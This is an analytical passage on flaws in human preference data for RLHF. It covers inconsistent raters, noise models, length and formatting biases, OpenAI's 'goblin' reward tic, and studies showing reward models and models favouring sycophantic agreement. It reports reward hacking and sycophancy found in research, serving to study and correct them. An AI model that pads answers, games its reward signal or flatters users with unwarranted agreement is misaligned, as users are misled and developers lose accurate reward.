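In the most striking case, one rater scored the same exchange, "Hello" followed by "Hi there! How can I help you today?", 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The rater's views about greetings probably don't explain the differences. In a case classed as a constructed preference, one rater gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same non-committal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The answer could seem balanced or evasive, and the rater may have noticed a different side of it each time.

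The 57% is a share of ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues had already selected for being inconsistent, so it doesn't mean that 57% of all ratings are non-attitudes, and they acknowledge that their analysis can't give a base rate. They also classed all 18 cases with generic content as non-attitudes and cite this as evidence against mere inattention. But they assigned that category partly by judging whether the content could support a preference, so their method partly produces the link. Their stronger argument is that PluriHarms excluded people who failed attention checks, though someone can pass those checks and still skim the hundredth prompt.

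### The median of 56.4%

An appendix reports that for the median rater in PRISM, 56.4% of similar pairs differed by at least 15 points, nearly three times the 20% above.

The two figures differ mainly because they come from different collections of pairs, and the wider collection contains far more pairs with large differences. In the appendix's collection of 43,933 pairs, about 31 per rater, the pooled rate is 54.9%, close to the median. A few steady raters lowering the pooled figure would therefore explain little of the gap.

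Ghafouri and colleagues matched pairs by the similarity of their prompts, and PRISM participants scored several models' answers to the same prompt. Many of the extra pairs are therefore probably one person scoring two different answers, which is how anyone expresses a preference. The rate also hardly changes as the prompts become more alike, from 54.0% at the loosest setting to 54.8% when the prompts are identical. If the figure came from instability under small changes of wording, it should drop as the wording converges. The 56.4% is best left out of any estimate of how unreliable raters are.

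### What filtering did to the labels

To see whether inconsistency affects the labels, Ghafouri and colleagues calculated an inconsistency ratio for each PluriHarms rater. They grouped prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured the variance of each rater's scores within each theme. They divided this by the average variance of random sets of the same size drawn from that rater's scores. If the variance within a theme is 400 and random sets average 800, the ratio is 0.5. A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores are no more alike within a theme than across themes.

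The more consistent half of the raters scored prompts 13.2 points higher for harm than the less consistent half, and the ratio correlated at −0.65 with a rater's average score. Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out the inconsistent raters flipped the majority label between harmful and not harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

In a hypothetical example of a flip, five raters score a request about how locksmiths open doors without a key, and a score above 50 counts as harmful.

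| Rater | Inconsistency ratio | Score | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.6 | 70 | Harmful |
| Ben | 0.7 | 65 | Harmful |
| Carla | 0.8 | 35 | Not harmful |
| Dov | 1.0 | 40 | Not harmful |
| Elif | 1.1 | 30 | Not harmful |

The panel votes three to two that the request is not harmful, with an average score of 48. Without Dov and Elif, it votes two to one that the request is harmful, with an average of 57. The result changes even though no rater changed their mind about locksmiths, because Dov and Elif lost their votes over how they scored other prompts.

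Both headline results need qualification. The 13 points are the gap between the two halves, though the abstract presents them as the shift that filtering causes. If the halves are equal in size, dropping one moves the overall average by half as much, about 6.6 points. For the flips, an appendix describes a simulation that repeatedly drew panels of five. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels of only consistent raters changed the majority label on 17 of 150 prompts (11%), and panels of only inconsistent raters changed it on 11. Together these make 28 changes, or 18.7%, very close to the published 18.6%, although the paper gives no calculation for that number. Keeping only consistent raters may therefore flip nearer one label in nine than one in five.

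The ratio itself is a bigger problem, because it does not measure whether people repeat their judgements. Li and colleagues built their prompts to run from harmless to dangerous, so scores within a theme should vary. For example, five prompts about explosives might range from a question about a mining museum to a request for a bomb recipe. A rater who gives all five 90 will tend to have a low ratio. A rater who reads each one and gives 5, 10, 40, 80 and 100 will tend to have a higher ratio and a lower average. Raters who judge by topic may therefore account for some of the link between consistency and strictness, and a filter based on this ratio would favour them.

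Stricter raters aren't necessarily more accurate. Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of online toxicity gave higher harm scores, while more educated, male and liberal raters gave lower ones, though such traits explained only a small part of the variation. They treat this disagreement as information about what different people regard as harm. Ghafouri and colleagues found that personal traits hardly predict the inconsistency ratio, so their filter wouldn't single out one demographic group. But it would still remove mostly lenient people, so a developer who used it for quality control would also be choosing a stricter standard of harm.

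The PluriHarms ratings are also of prompts, whereas a reward model scores answers. A prompt about self-harm may sound alarming even when the best answer to it is calm and useful. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model on the filtered ratings, and they say it is an open question whether doing so would help.

### Keeping everyone and modelling the noise

A developer can estimate how often raters slip and correct for it instead of removing them. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) define a rater's primary label as the one they would give most often if they could label the same item many times without remembering their earlier answers. A developer can estimate how often labels differ from the primary label by having raters label the same items more than once.

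Suppose there are two possible labels and each has a chance p of being a slip. Two labels from the same rater will differ when exactly one is a slip, which happens with probability

r = 2p(1 − p)

If raters contradict themselves on 18% of repeated questions, then p, the chance that an answer differs from the rater's usual one, is 10%. Asking every rater about every item several times is impractical, so Gordon and colleagues estimate p by pooling repeated ratings from items on which raters disagree to a similar degree.

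They then correct the split among raters for slips. If a share s of raters chose a label and the slip rate is p, the estimated share who have it as their primary label is (s − p)/(1 − 2p), or zero if that is negative. With a 10% slip rate, a 40% minority becomes 37.5%, so almost all of the dissent is real. A 10% minority becomes zero, because slips alone could account for it.

Gordon and colleagues used this to judge classifiers against each rater's stable opinion. Developers had reported a score of 0.95 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance) on a well-known task of detecting toxic comments. After the correction, even a classifier that always gave the majority's label could reach only 0.73, because so many people stably disagree with the majority. They also object to deleting contested items for this reason, since the people who hold the minority view will still be there when the system is in use.

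More elaborate noise models describe each rater's habits. *STABLEVAL* (2026) estimates how likely each rater is to report each score at each true level of correctness. Its algorithm alternates between estimating these probabilities and estimating the true levels, which lets it correct for a rater who habitually marks low.

If such models work well enough, a developer may not need to settle whether a rating is a "genuine" preference. Ghafouri and colleagues are sympathetic to this view, and agree that someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference for A that is worth learning from. But the same 75% could come from a surface feature that drew the rater's attention, and a model that treats all variation as random can't separate the two cases. They would like noise models to represent such systematic effects explicitly, using the survey literature to decide which effects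 to include.

That seems a fair answer to *STABLEVAL* in particular. It gives each rater one table for all items, so it can describe a rater who is always lenient, but not one who turns strict on seeing the words "ignoring alarms". It also assumes that every answer has a true level to recover, which is reasonable for a sum or a date but less so for an answer about Kanye West. Even so, the richer models waste less data than dropping raters does, and a developer can fit them to the same repeats.

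### Consistent raters with a consistent bias

Neither filtering nor noise modelling can detect a bias that a rater applies every time. A primary label is only the rater's usual response. For example, a rater who consistently prefers reassuring answers about a changing mole would pass every repeat test.

Raters may also be individually consistent while judging different things. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people judged how similar two texts were, and their judgements stayed highly stable when the same pairs were shown again later in reverse order. Yet agreement between people on similarity of meaning was only 0.33, on a scale where 1 is perfect. These judgements were not preferences, but they show that people can agree closely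 with their own earlier answers and much less with each other. Interviewing raters about how they understand the question would reveal more here than repeating the same comparisons.

Filtering can even strengthen a bias. Raters chose the friendly opening 60% of the time. That could happen if half of them pick at random on such pairs, while in the other half 70% always choose the friendly version and 30% always choose the plain one. If the developer uses repeated pairs to identify the random half and drops them, the remaining raters choose the friendly version 70% of the time, the same split as among the café owners. At beta = 0.1, training then multiplies the odds of a friendly opening by about 4,800 instead of 58.

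In this example, filtering makes the data more consistent by any measure, but it also makes the policy trained on them more lopsided. Before training on the filtered data, a developer who drops inconsistent raters should therefore compare the remaining raters' preferences with the full group's, especially on flattery, reassurance and strictness.

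## Finding and removing trivial features that earn reward

A consistent, attentive rater can still teach a reward model to favour something she does not care about. Suppose she compares 200 pairs of answers to tax questions and always picks the one that explains more. Those answers also tend to be longer, so word count predicts most of her choices, and the reward model can end up scoring length. Training then pushes the policy to add words in the easiest ways, such as restating the question or closing with a summary, and users get longer answers that explain no more than before.

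*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls such traits "survivor features" because they survive when developers compress many criteria into one score. Training favours them because they are easier to produce than a better answer.

Raters also use surface features as shortcuts. They can notice a confident tone immediately but have to search to check a fact. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five language models answer requests under hidden instructions to sound authoritative or cautious. Crowdworkers were told to look facts up and mark the errors, and the researchers marked a sample themselves. Without any instruction about tone, crowdworkers found factual errors in 4.3% of answers and the researchers in 20.3%. The figures were 2.2% and 24.6% for authoritative answers, and 7.1% and 12.5% for cautious ones.

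The researchers' own error counts cover only about 60 answers per style, so authoritative answers may not contain more errors than ordinary ones. But the crowdworkers missed most errors in both styles, and reported fewer when the answer sounded confident. Other crowdworkers, who scored overall quality, also gave higher scores to more assertive answers (a correlation of 0.68). Scores also rose with length until the answers became repetitive.

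### How much of the improvement is length

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of RLHF's apparent gains came from longer answers, using three datasets. In WebGPT, people compared answers to general questions. Stack used upvotes on technical forums in place of direct comparisons. RLCD consists of conversations in which a language model was prompted to write both the better and the worse answer, so no rater was involved.

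| Dataset | How often the longer answer won in the data | Correlation of reward with length | Average tokens before and after training | Share of reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 | 100 → 230 | 2% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 0.55 | 203 → 257 | 53% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 | 59 → 94 | 27% |

For the last column, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into groups 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward before and after training within each group. If training only makes answers longer, the reward rises overall but stays flat within the groups, which is nearly what happened on WebGPT. Few of the new WebGPT answers were as short as the old ones, so that comparison rests on little data. In a run with a heavier KL penalty, where the lengths overlapped more, the share was 15%, which is still low.

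In the WebGPT row, the reward followed length closely even though the longer answer won only 55.7% of the time. Singhal and colleagues looked at how confidently the reward model predicted each training pair. On most pairs it had almost no confidence either way. The longer answer had won in most of the pairs it confidently got right, and the shorter answer had won in most of the pairs it confidently got wrong. Length was one of the few features the model could easily learn from this data.

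They then dropped the reward model and rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. The resulting policy beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. Ordinary RLHF beat the starting model in 58%, 58% and 63%.

The judges in this experiment were language models, which may favour long answers, but length alone did not decide their choices. Singhal and colleagues took the longest of eight answers from the starting model, and these won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, although they were longer than the length-trained policy's answers. The researchers suggest that the KL penalty discourages padding and repetition, so the policy reaches the target by adding description. If so, some of the added length was useful, and a developer who treats all of it as a defect will remove real improvements.

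More recent reward models differ in how they treat length. *PIKA* (2025), which describes a training dataset, used a reward model to choose among five answers to each of 5,000 prompts. The model picked the longest answer for 30.8% of prompts, compared with 20% by chance, and reward correlated with length at 0.31. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found some length bias in every reward model it tested, but several newer ones favored shorter answers. Their developers had curated the data to discourage verbosity, and these models could score a concise wrong answer above a correct one.

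### Testing a feature with matched pairs

A developer who suspects that a feature earns reward first has to define it precisely enough to count it in answers or add it to them. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts characters, line breaks, exclamation marks and the double asterisks that mark bold text. If these counts rise with the reward, that is only a hint that the features themselves earn it, since an answer with many paragraphs may also have more content.

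The next step is to build counterfactual pairs, meaning two versions of the same answer that differ only in the feature. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, 2025) did this for length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy, with 100 prompts for each. A language model rewrote each answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original, so that any other changes the model tends to make would appear in both.

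The developer then scores both versions. Bharadwaj and colleagues report how often the version with the feature scores higher. The size of the gap is also worth reporting. If bold text always adds 0.01 to the reward, the bold version scores higher every time, but at beta = 0.1 training raises the odds of bold text by only about 10%. If it adds 0.5, training at the same beta multiplies the odds by about 148.

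Finally, careful raters have to judge the same pairs, because the right win rate for a feature is not always 50%. Bharadwaj and colleagues collected three judgements on each pair and took the majority. Across four open reward models, the longer version won 60.1% of the time on average, but raters preferred it in only 33.7% of pairs. The version with more jargon won 47.5% of the time, which is close to even, but raters preferred it in only 20.9% of pairs. The version with a list won 89.5% of the time, and raters preferred it about as often. Averaged over the five features, the reward models' choices differed from the raters' majority choice on 39.4% of pairs.

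The result for lists needs careful interpretation. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data, when only one answer had a list, that answer was chosen 65.5% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters reacted more strongly in the test because the pairs isolated the feature and made it more noticeable. Someone who sees the same paragraph with and without bullets may well pick the version with bullets but still not want them in every reply for a month.

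It is also hard to make pairs that differ in only one respect. The instruction for length was to make the answer longer and change nothing else, but in the paper's example, the longer version of a sentence about the benefits of exercise adds a recommendation of 30 minutes a day and a mention of the hormone cortisol. A reward model that scores this version higher may be responding to the extra information rather than the length. The appendix also has an error in the instruction for removing list formatting, which tells the model to remove agreeable language instead. This is probably a copying mistake, but anyone reusing the prompts would need to correct it. Reading a few dozen pairs before scoring them would catch both problems.

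A developer can avoid artificial rewrites by collecting real comparisons in which people chose the shorter or plainer answer. *BiasReducer* (2026) builds such a test set from 140,000 votes on a public site for comparing chatbots. These pairs show whether a reward model errs when style and preference conflict, but not how much reward the style itself earns, because the answers also differ in many other ways.

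### Tracing the goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a search for a rewarded feature that nobody had thought to test. After users complained that GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, was overfamiliar, OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for both to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but this did not look especially alarming at the time.

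The creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked at where they appeared. At the time, ChatGPT had an optional "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions asked for a playful mentor who undercuts pretension. It accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times the rate per response in the rest of ChatGPT. A general internet trend could not explain such a high concentration in one personality.

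OpenAI then compared reinforcement learning outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out. It tended to score outputs with either word higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

This is close to a matched-pair test but weaker, because the outputs came from separate attempts at a task and could differ in much more than one word. An output that mentioned a goblin may have been more playful throughout, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. Swapping "goblin" for "bug" in the same output and scoring it again would have separated the effect of the word from the effect of playfulness, but OpenAI reports no such test. The 76.2% is also a share of datasets, and OpenAI does not say how large the difference in reward was.

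OpenAI also does not say that this reward was learned from human ratings. It may have come from a language model following written instructions, or from something else. The case shows how to trace a habit back to a reward, but it is not evidence that raters preferred responses that mention goblins.

The reward applied only under the Nerdy instructions, but as creature words became more common with those instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from one setting to the other. It also describes how reusing outputs can reinforce such a habit. Some high-reward outputs contain the tic, developers use model outputs as examples for later fine-tuning, and the next model learns the tic as part of ordinary good writing. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres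 and pigeons also appeared suspiciously often, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins, gremlins and other creatures, and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. As a stopgap, OpenAI instructed the model in Codex, its coding tool, to avoid creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant", according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. An instruction like this hides the habit only in the product that uses it, because it doesn't change the model.

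### Penalising length

When the feature is length, the simplest correction is to subtract a fixed amount from the reward for every token. Suppose the penalty is 0.01 per token, and an answer about a changing mole includes a 50-token sentence explaining which changes a doctor should check. If that sentence adds 0.4 to the reward model's score, the 0.5 penalty outweighs it, and training pushes the policy to leave the sentence out. The penalty is the same for a warning as for padding, so it works only to the extent that the reward model already scores warnings higher than padding.

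Singhal and colleagues tried a penalty that grew with answer length. On WebGPT and Stack, the reward did not rise during training. On RLCD, the penalty cut average length from 94 to 72 tokens, but the judges preferred the new policy to the one trained without it in only 44% of comparisons. Other training constraints, such as a heavier KL penalty, usually shortened the answers too, but never to the starting model's length.

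They got more striking results, good and bad, by balancing the preference data. For each difference in length, they discarded pairs until the longer and the shorter answer won equally often. On Stack, the policy's answers then averaged 148 tokens, fewer than before RLHF, and judges preferred them to the ordinary policy's 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the balanced reward model was right on only 52.6% of test pairs, barely better than chance, so it learned almost nothing once length no longer predicted the winner. On RLCD, the correlation with length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

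A length penalty can do more damage in training on reasoning problems, where a long answer may contain necessary steps. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work in which always-on penalties caused the model's reasoning to collapse.

### Splitting the reward in two

*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) corrects for length within the reward model by giving it two outputs, one for length and one for quality. Training fits their sum to the raters' choices. Extra terms in the loss maximize the length output's correlation with length and push the quality output's correlation with length toward zero. The developer then discards the length output and trains the policy on the quality output.

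This reward model was trained on 22,065 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that people wrote and ranked. Kendall's tau between reward and length, which measures how closely the two rankings agree, fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy at predicting raters' choices fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%.

Much of the bias toward longer answers remained. The quality output agreed with raters 82.4% of the time when they had chosen the longer answer, but only 45.4% of the time when they had chosen the shorter one. Raters chose the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs. These figures imply that the quality output scored the longer answer higher in about 73% of pairs, compared with about 78% for an ordinary reward model, so the correction removed less than half of the excess over the raters' 66%.

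One likely reason is that the loss removes correlation across a batch of answers to many prompts. But the policy learns only from differences in reward between answers to the same prompt, and a bias within prompts can remain even when the overall correlation is zero. A developer using this method should also check the correlation within each prompt.

Training on the quality output improved the policies. Because GPT-4, the judge, may favour long answers, Chen and colleagues compared policies whose answers had the same average length. At average lengths of about 210 tokens or more, the best policies trained on the quality output beat the best ones trained on ordinary reward models, even when the ordinary training included a length penalty and more tuning. Eight college students also compared answers to 60 prompts at each of three lengths, and preferred the quality output's policies at all three.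 Their guidelines asked them to value brevity, but this should not have decided the result because the lengths were matched.

### Training on altered pairs

Developers can also use counterfactual pairs as training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues took preference pairs in which neither answer had the feature, used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer, and trained the reward model to keep preferring the chosen one. Between 500 and 1,000 examples per feature were enough to change the scores.

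| Feature | How often the version with it won, before | After | Change in disagreement with raters, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 60% | 45% | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Jargon | 48% | 22% | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Vagueness | 61% | 31% | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Lists | 90% | 80% | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

The method clearly brought the reward models closer to raters on jargon and vagueness. On length, it made them choose the longer version less often, but the interval for disagreement is so wide that they may not have agreed with raters any more than before. A reward model can choose the longer answer as often as raters do but on different pairs. On lists, the reward models had matched raters before the correction moved them away. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, stayed about the same. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train a policy on the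 corrected rewards, so the effect on a policy's answers is unknown.

The way they built the pairs helps explain the overcorrection. In every new example, the feature appears only in the losing answer. The reward model can fit these examples by learning that jargon is bad, when the developer wanted it to learn that jargon is irrelevant. To teach this, the new data would also need pairs in which a good answer with jargon beats a bad one without it. A surgeon asking about a procedure wants the technical terms, and a reward model that generally penalizes them will serve her worse.

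Whether a response should include a list also depends on the prompt. Someone asking for a packing list wants one, while someone asking how long to boil an egg does not. When labelling the training data, Bharadwaj and colleagues had a model record whether each prompt called for a list, but they give no separate results for prompts that did. Separate results would show whether a correction had removed lists only from responses that didn't need them.

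### Features missing from the list

Each of these corrections needs someone to name the feature beforehand, and nobody would have thought to name goblins. Automated searches may help. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), a system generated explanations for a reward model's scores on 50 pairs of answers, tested them on altered versions and combined those that held up into six suspected biases, including redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and numerical statements of uncertainty. Training against these biases improved three reward models on two tests of bias and largely preserved their general accuracy. But a search over 50 pairs would probably miss a word that appears once in several thousand answers.

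Removing one feature can also make the reward model rely more on another. In the tax example, the fuller explanations were longer, but they probably also had more headings and technical terms. If the developer stops the reward model from using length, headings still predict the rater's choices, and training can make the model rely on them instead. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes this effect, which arises when a reward model relies on several related surface features that each carry some information about quality. The policy could then pass a length test while filling its answers with headings. After each correction, a developer therefore needs to rerun the tests for the other features and read a sample of the new policy's answers for habits that none of the tests cover.

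## Measuring whether the ratings reward agreement and flattery

Agreement is harder to test for than length or a pet word, because it is part of what an answer says and is often right. If a user says that the Earth orbits the Sun, a good answer agrees. A reward model that scores agreement highly may have learned that raters like agreement for its own sake, or only that users are often correct. To measure how much ratings cause sycophancy, a developer has to separate these two possibilities and check how sycophantic the language model was before training on ratings.

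### The evidence against the raters

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) made the best-known case that human ratings are partly responsible for sycophancy. They used 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of crowdworkers' choices. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or closer to the user's beliefs. A regression on these features correctly predicted the crowdworkers' choices for 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

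Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Raters also rewarded truthfulness. With everything else equal, no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. But even a 56% win rate corresponds to a reward gap of 0.24, which at beta = 0.1 multiplies the odds of the feature by about 11.

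In a second experiment, a user stated one of 266 misconceptions and asked for a comment. The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored a convincing answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also tended to choose explained corrections over agreeing answers, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

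These comparisons were deliberately hard for the truthful answers to win. Sharma and colleagues generated 4,096 agreeing answers to each misconception and kept the one a reward model scored highest, but they describe no such selection for the corrections. The 95% figure also comes from comparing a developed argument with a bare denial, so it may partly reflect a preference for explanations. The crowdworkers weren't the people who held the misconceptions, so their choices show how often a persuasive falsehood convinces people rather than how much people enjoy hearing that they are right.

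Optimising against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects. With best-of-N sampling, answers became less likely to adopt a user's mistaken belief or repeat a user's error. During reinforcement learning, however, Claude 2 repeated users' errors more often and gave more flattering feedback on arguments users said they liked. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so Sharma and colleagues concluded that earlier stages of training had probably contributed too.

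People may be more easily pleased by flattery about themselves. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) summarises research that Myra Cheng and others published in *Science* in 2026. Users rated sycophantic models higher in quality and trusted them more. Yet after talking to such models about a conflict, they were more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. A rating given at the end of the conversation records the user's approval but not what happens to the relationship afterwards. This is a particular risk when developers train on users' own ratings, as OpenAI did for the GPT-4o update it withdrew.

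### Telling warranted agreement from sycophancy

Simply counting agreement would treat a correct "yes" as a fault. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model that grades in two steps, first checking whether the user's claim deserves agreement.

It first labels each claim as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, value-based or unverifiable. It also records how open to disagreement the user seems, and how much harm wrongly agreeing or wrongly objecting would cause.

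Then it gives the answer an agreeability score on a seven-step scale, from strongly challenging the claim (0) to explicitly validating it (6), with omission and implicit validation in between. The score and the validity label together determine whether the answer is flagged for inappropriate agreement, which means failing to challenge a claim that called for it. A separate flag marks inappropriate pushback, such as strongly challenging a true claim.

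Suppose Ruth writes that a café can't fail if its owner works hard enough, and asks for help with her resignation letter. The grader can flag an answer that drafts the letter without questioning the claim, even if the answer never says she is right. It would not flag an answer that calls her excitement understandable and then questions the claim, because sympathy alone doesn't count as agreement.

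To validate the grader, three of the researchers labelled 299 answers, discussed their disagreements and settled on final labels. The grader matched their majority on 275 answers (92%). In all 24 mismatches, it flagged an answer that the majority had accepted, so it overcounts inappropriate agreement. It also matched the labels that five experts had agreed on for 92 of 99 further answers.

The grades were less certain on actual preference data. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave three language models the same instructions, any two models agreed on 71–78% of the flags. They agreed only 54–61% of the time on which of two answers was more agreeable, with ties allowed. Random grading errors would pull any measured preference for agreement towards zero, so the true preference could be somewhat stronger than measured.

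### What people chose in three datasets

Bhattacharjee and colleagues applied the grader to HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena collects votes from users of a public site that compares chatbots. Community Alignment contains choices by annotators who were recruited in five countries for a study of differences in values. The analysis covered only conversations in which the user made a claim.

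| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer was more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Preferred answer was less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Margin, in points | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| More agreeable answer's share of wins, without ties | 59% | 59% | 52% |
| Only the preferred answer agreed inappropriately | 8.8% | 10.9% | 6.6% |
| Only the rejected answer agreed inappropriately | 6.4% | 8.8% | 6.5% |
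| Inappropriately agreeing answer's share of wins, without ties | 58% | 55% | 50% |

The two rows of shares are calculated from the published percentages. In HH-RLHF, the two answers were equally agreeable in 39.6% of pairs. The more agreeable answer won in 35.5% of pairs and lost in 24.9%, so it won 59% of the pairs that differed in agreeableness. If agreeableness were the only difference, the fitted reward gap would be ln(35.5/24.9) = 0.35. At beta = 0.1, that gap would multiply the odds of the more agreeable answer by about 35.

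This calculation ignores confounders, and there are probably many. The more agreeable answer may also be longer, more accurate or more willing to do what the user asked. The regression by Sharma and colleagues, which held other features constant, gave at most 56% on the same dataset.

In HH-RLHF, when only one of the two answers agreed inappropriately, raters preferred it 58% of the time, almost the same share as for agreeableness in general. The net gap is only 2.3 points, mostly because both answers received the same flag in 85% of pairs. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the preference for inappropriate agreement as slight, based on this gap and those of 2.0 points in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. That description does fit Community Alignment, where raters were close to neutral.

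Much of the preference is for justified agreement. When users made valid factual claims, the margin was 14.5 points in HH-RLHF, 14.2 in Chatbot Arena and 4.1 in Community Alignment. Raters also disliked unjustified objections. When only one of two Chatbot Arena answers pushed back inappropriately, it lost about 74% of the time. Training a reward model to penalize all agreement would therefore override some of the raters' good judgement.

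The datasets differ most when the user is wrong. On invalid claims about morals or relationships, the margin was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The exact sizes are uncertain because these groups of pairs are smaller (the researchers report any with more than 100) and the results have no error intervals. But among Community Alignment's annotators in the United States, the more agreeable answer had a 10.1-point advantage on invalid factual claims, over 375 pairs.

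The user's tone also seems to matter. In Chatbot Arena, when a user made an invalid claim but invited criticism, voters slightly favoured the less agreeable answer (a margin of −3.5). Voters' overall preference for agreement there was higher on high-stakes claims (16.3 points) than on low-stakes ones (7.8), while in HH-RLHF it fell from 12.5 on low-stakes claims to 2.9 on high-stakes ones.

Who rates the answers may be one reason for these differences. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because a rater who shares the misconception will tend to prefer the answer that repeats it. Chatbot Arena's users vote on answers to their own prompts, and its result on invalid moral claims fits the conjecture. But the datasets also differ in their prompts, the models that wrote the answers and the instructions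 to raters. To test the conjecture, a developer could have the people who wrote the prompts and independent raters judge the same pairs of answers.

### Sycophancy before preference tuning

None of this shows how much of a finished model's sycophancy comes from ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined the labels without training a model on them. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) addressed this question by testing models after each stage of training. They used three model families whose developers publish the intermediate versions: SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters), OLMo 3 (7 billion) and Tülu 3 (8 billion).

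Before preference tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers in supervised fine-tuning. The table gives sycophancy scores, in per cent, after each stage.

| Test | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer when the user objects | 53.4 → 48.0 | 60.5 → 63.8 | 50.9 → 45.1 |
| Sides with the user's stated opinion | 91.8 → 91.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Validates, avoids directness or accepts the user's framing in personal matters | 76.6 → 74.2 | 83.9 → 87.9 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

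In every case, the fine-tuned model already scored at least 92% as high as the preference-tuned model. Preference tuning raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. Some of the larger changes came from other stages. In SmolLM3, fine-tuning raised the rate of abandoning correct answers from 24.5% to 53.4%. OLMo 3's largest rise on the opinion test, 11.7 points, came after preference tuning, when developers trained the model on tasks with checkable answers.

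The 92% figure slightly understates the importance of preference tuning. On the opinion test, a model that ignored the user would score about 50%, so only the excess over 50 is sycophancy. Tülu 3's excess was 22.1 points after pre-training, 34.8 after fine-tuning and 42.0 after preference tuning, so 83% of it was present before preference tuning. The odds that Tülu 3 sided with the user doubled during preference tuning. Even so, the four cases in which the score fell are hard to reconcile with the idea that preference tuning generally creates sycophancy.

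Yang and colleagues also examined the training data. They found a direction in each model's activations that separated answers agreeing with a user's opinion from answers disagreeing with it, and measured how strongly each training example activated that direction. On average, fine-tuning and preference data activated it about equally in two of the three model families. The four datasets that activated it most strongly in each family were all fine-tuning datasets. Fine-tuning also used 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference training.

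That volume is weaker evidence than it appears, because fine-tuning trains a model to imitate an answer, while preference tuning trains it on the difference between two answers. A preference dataset with a low average score could still teach agreement if the chosen answers scored higher than the rejected ones, as they did in all three families. Also, many of the highest-scoring datasets were about personas and full of words such as "glad" and "pleased", so the direction may partly measure a cheerful tone.

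### Could the bias arrive through the fine-tuning data?

Yang and colleagues point out a gap in their own argument. Frontier models generated a sizeable part of the fine-tuning data, and developers had already preference-tuned those models. The ratings could therefore have influenced the new model before it was trained on any preference pairs.

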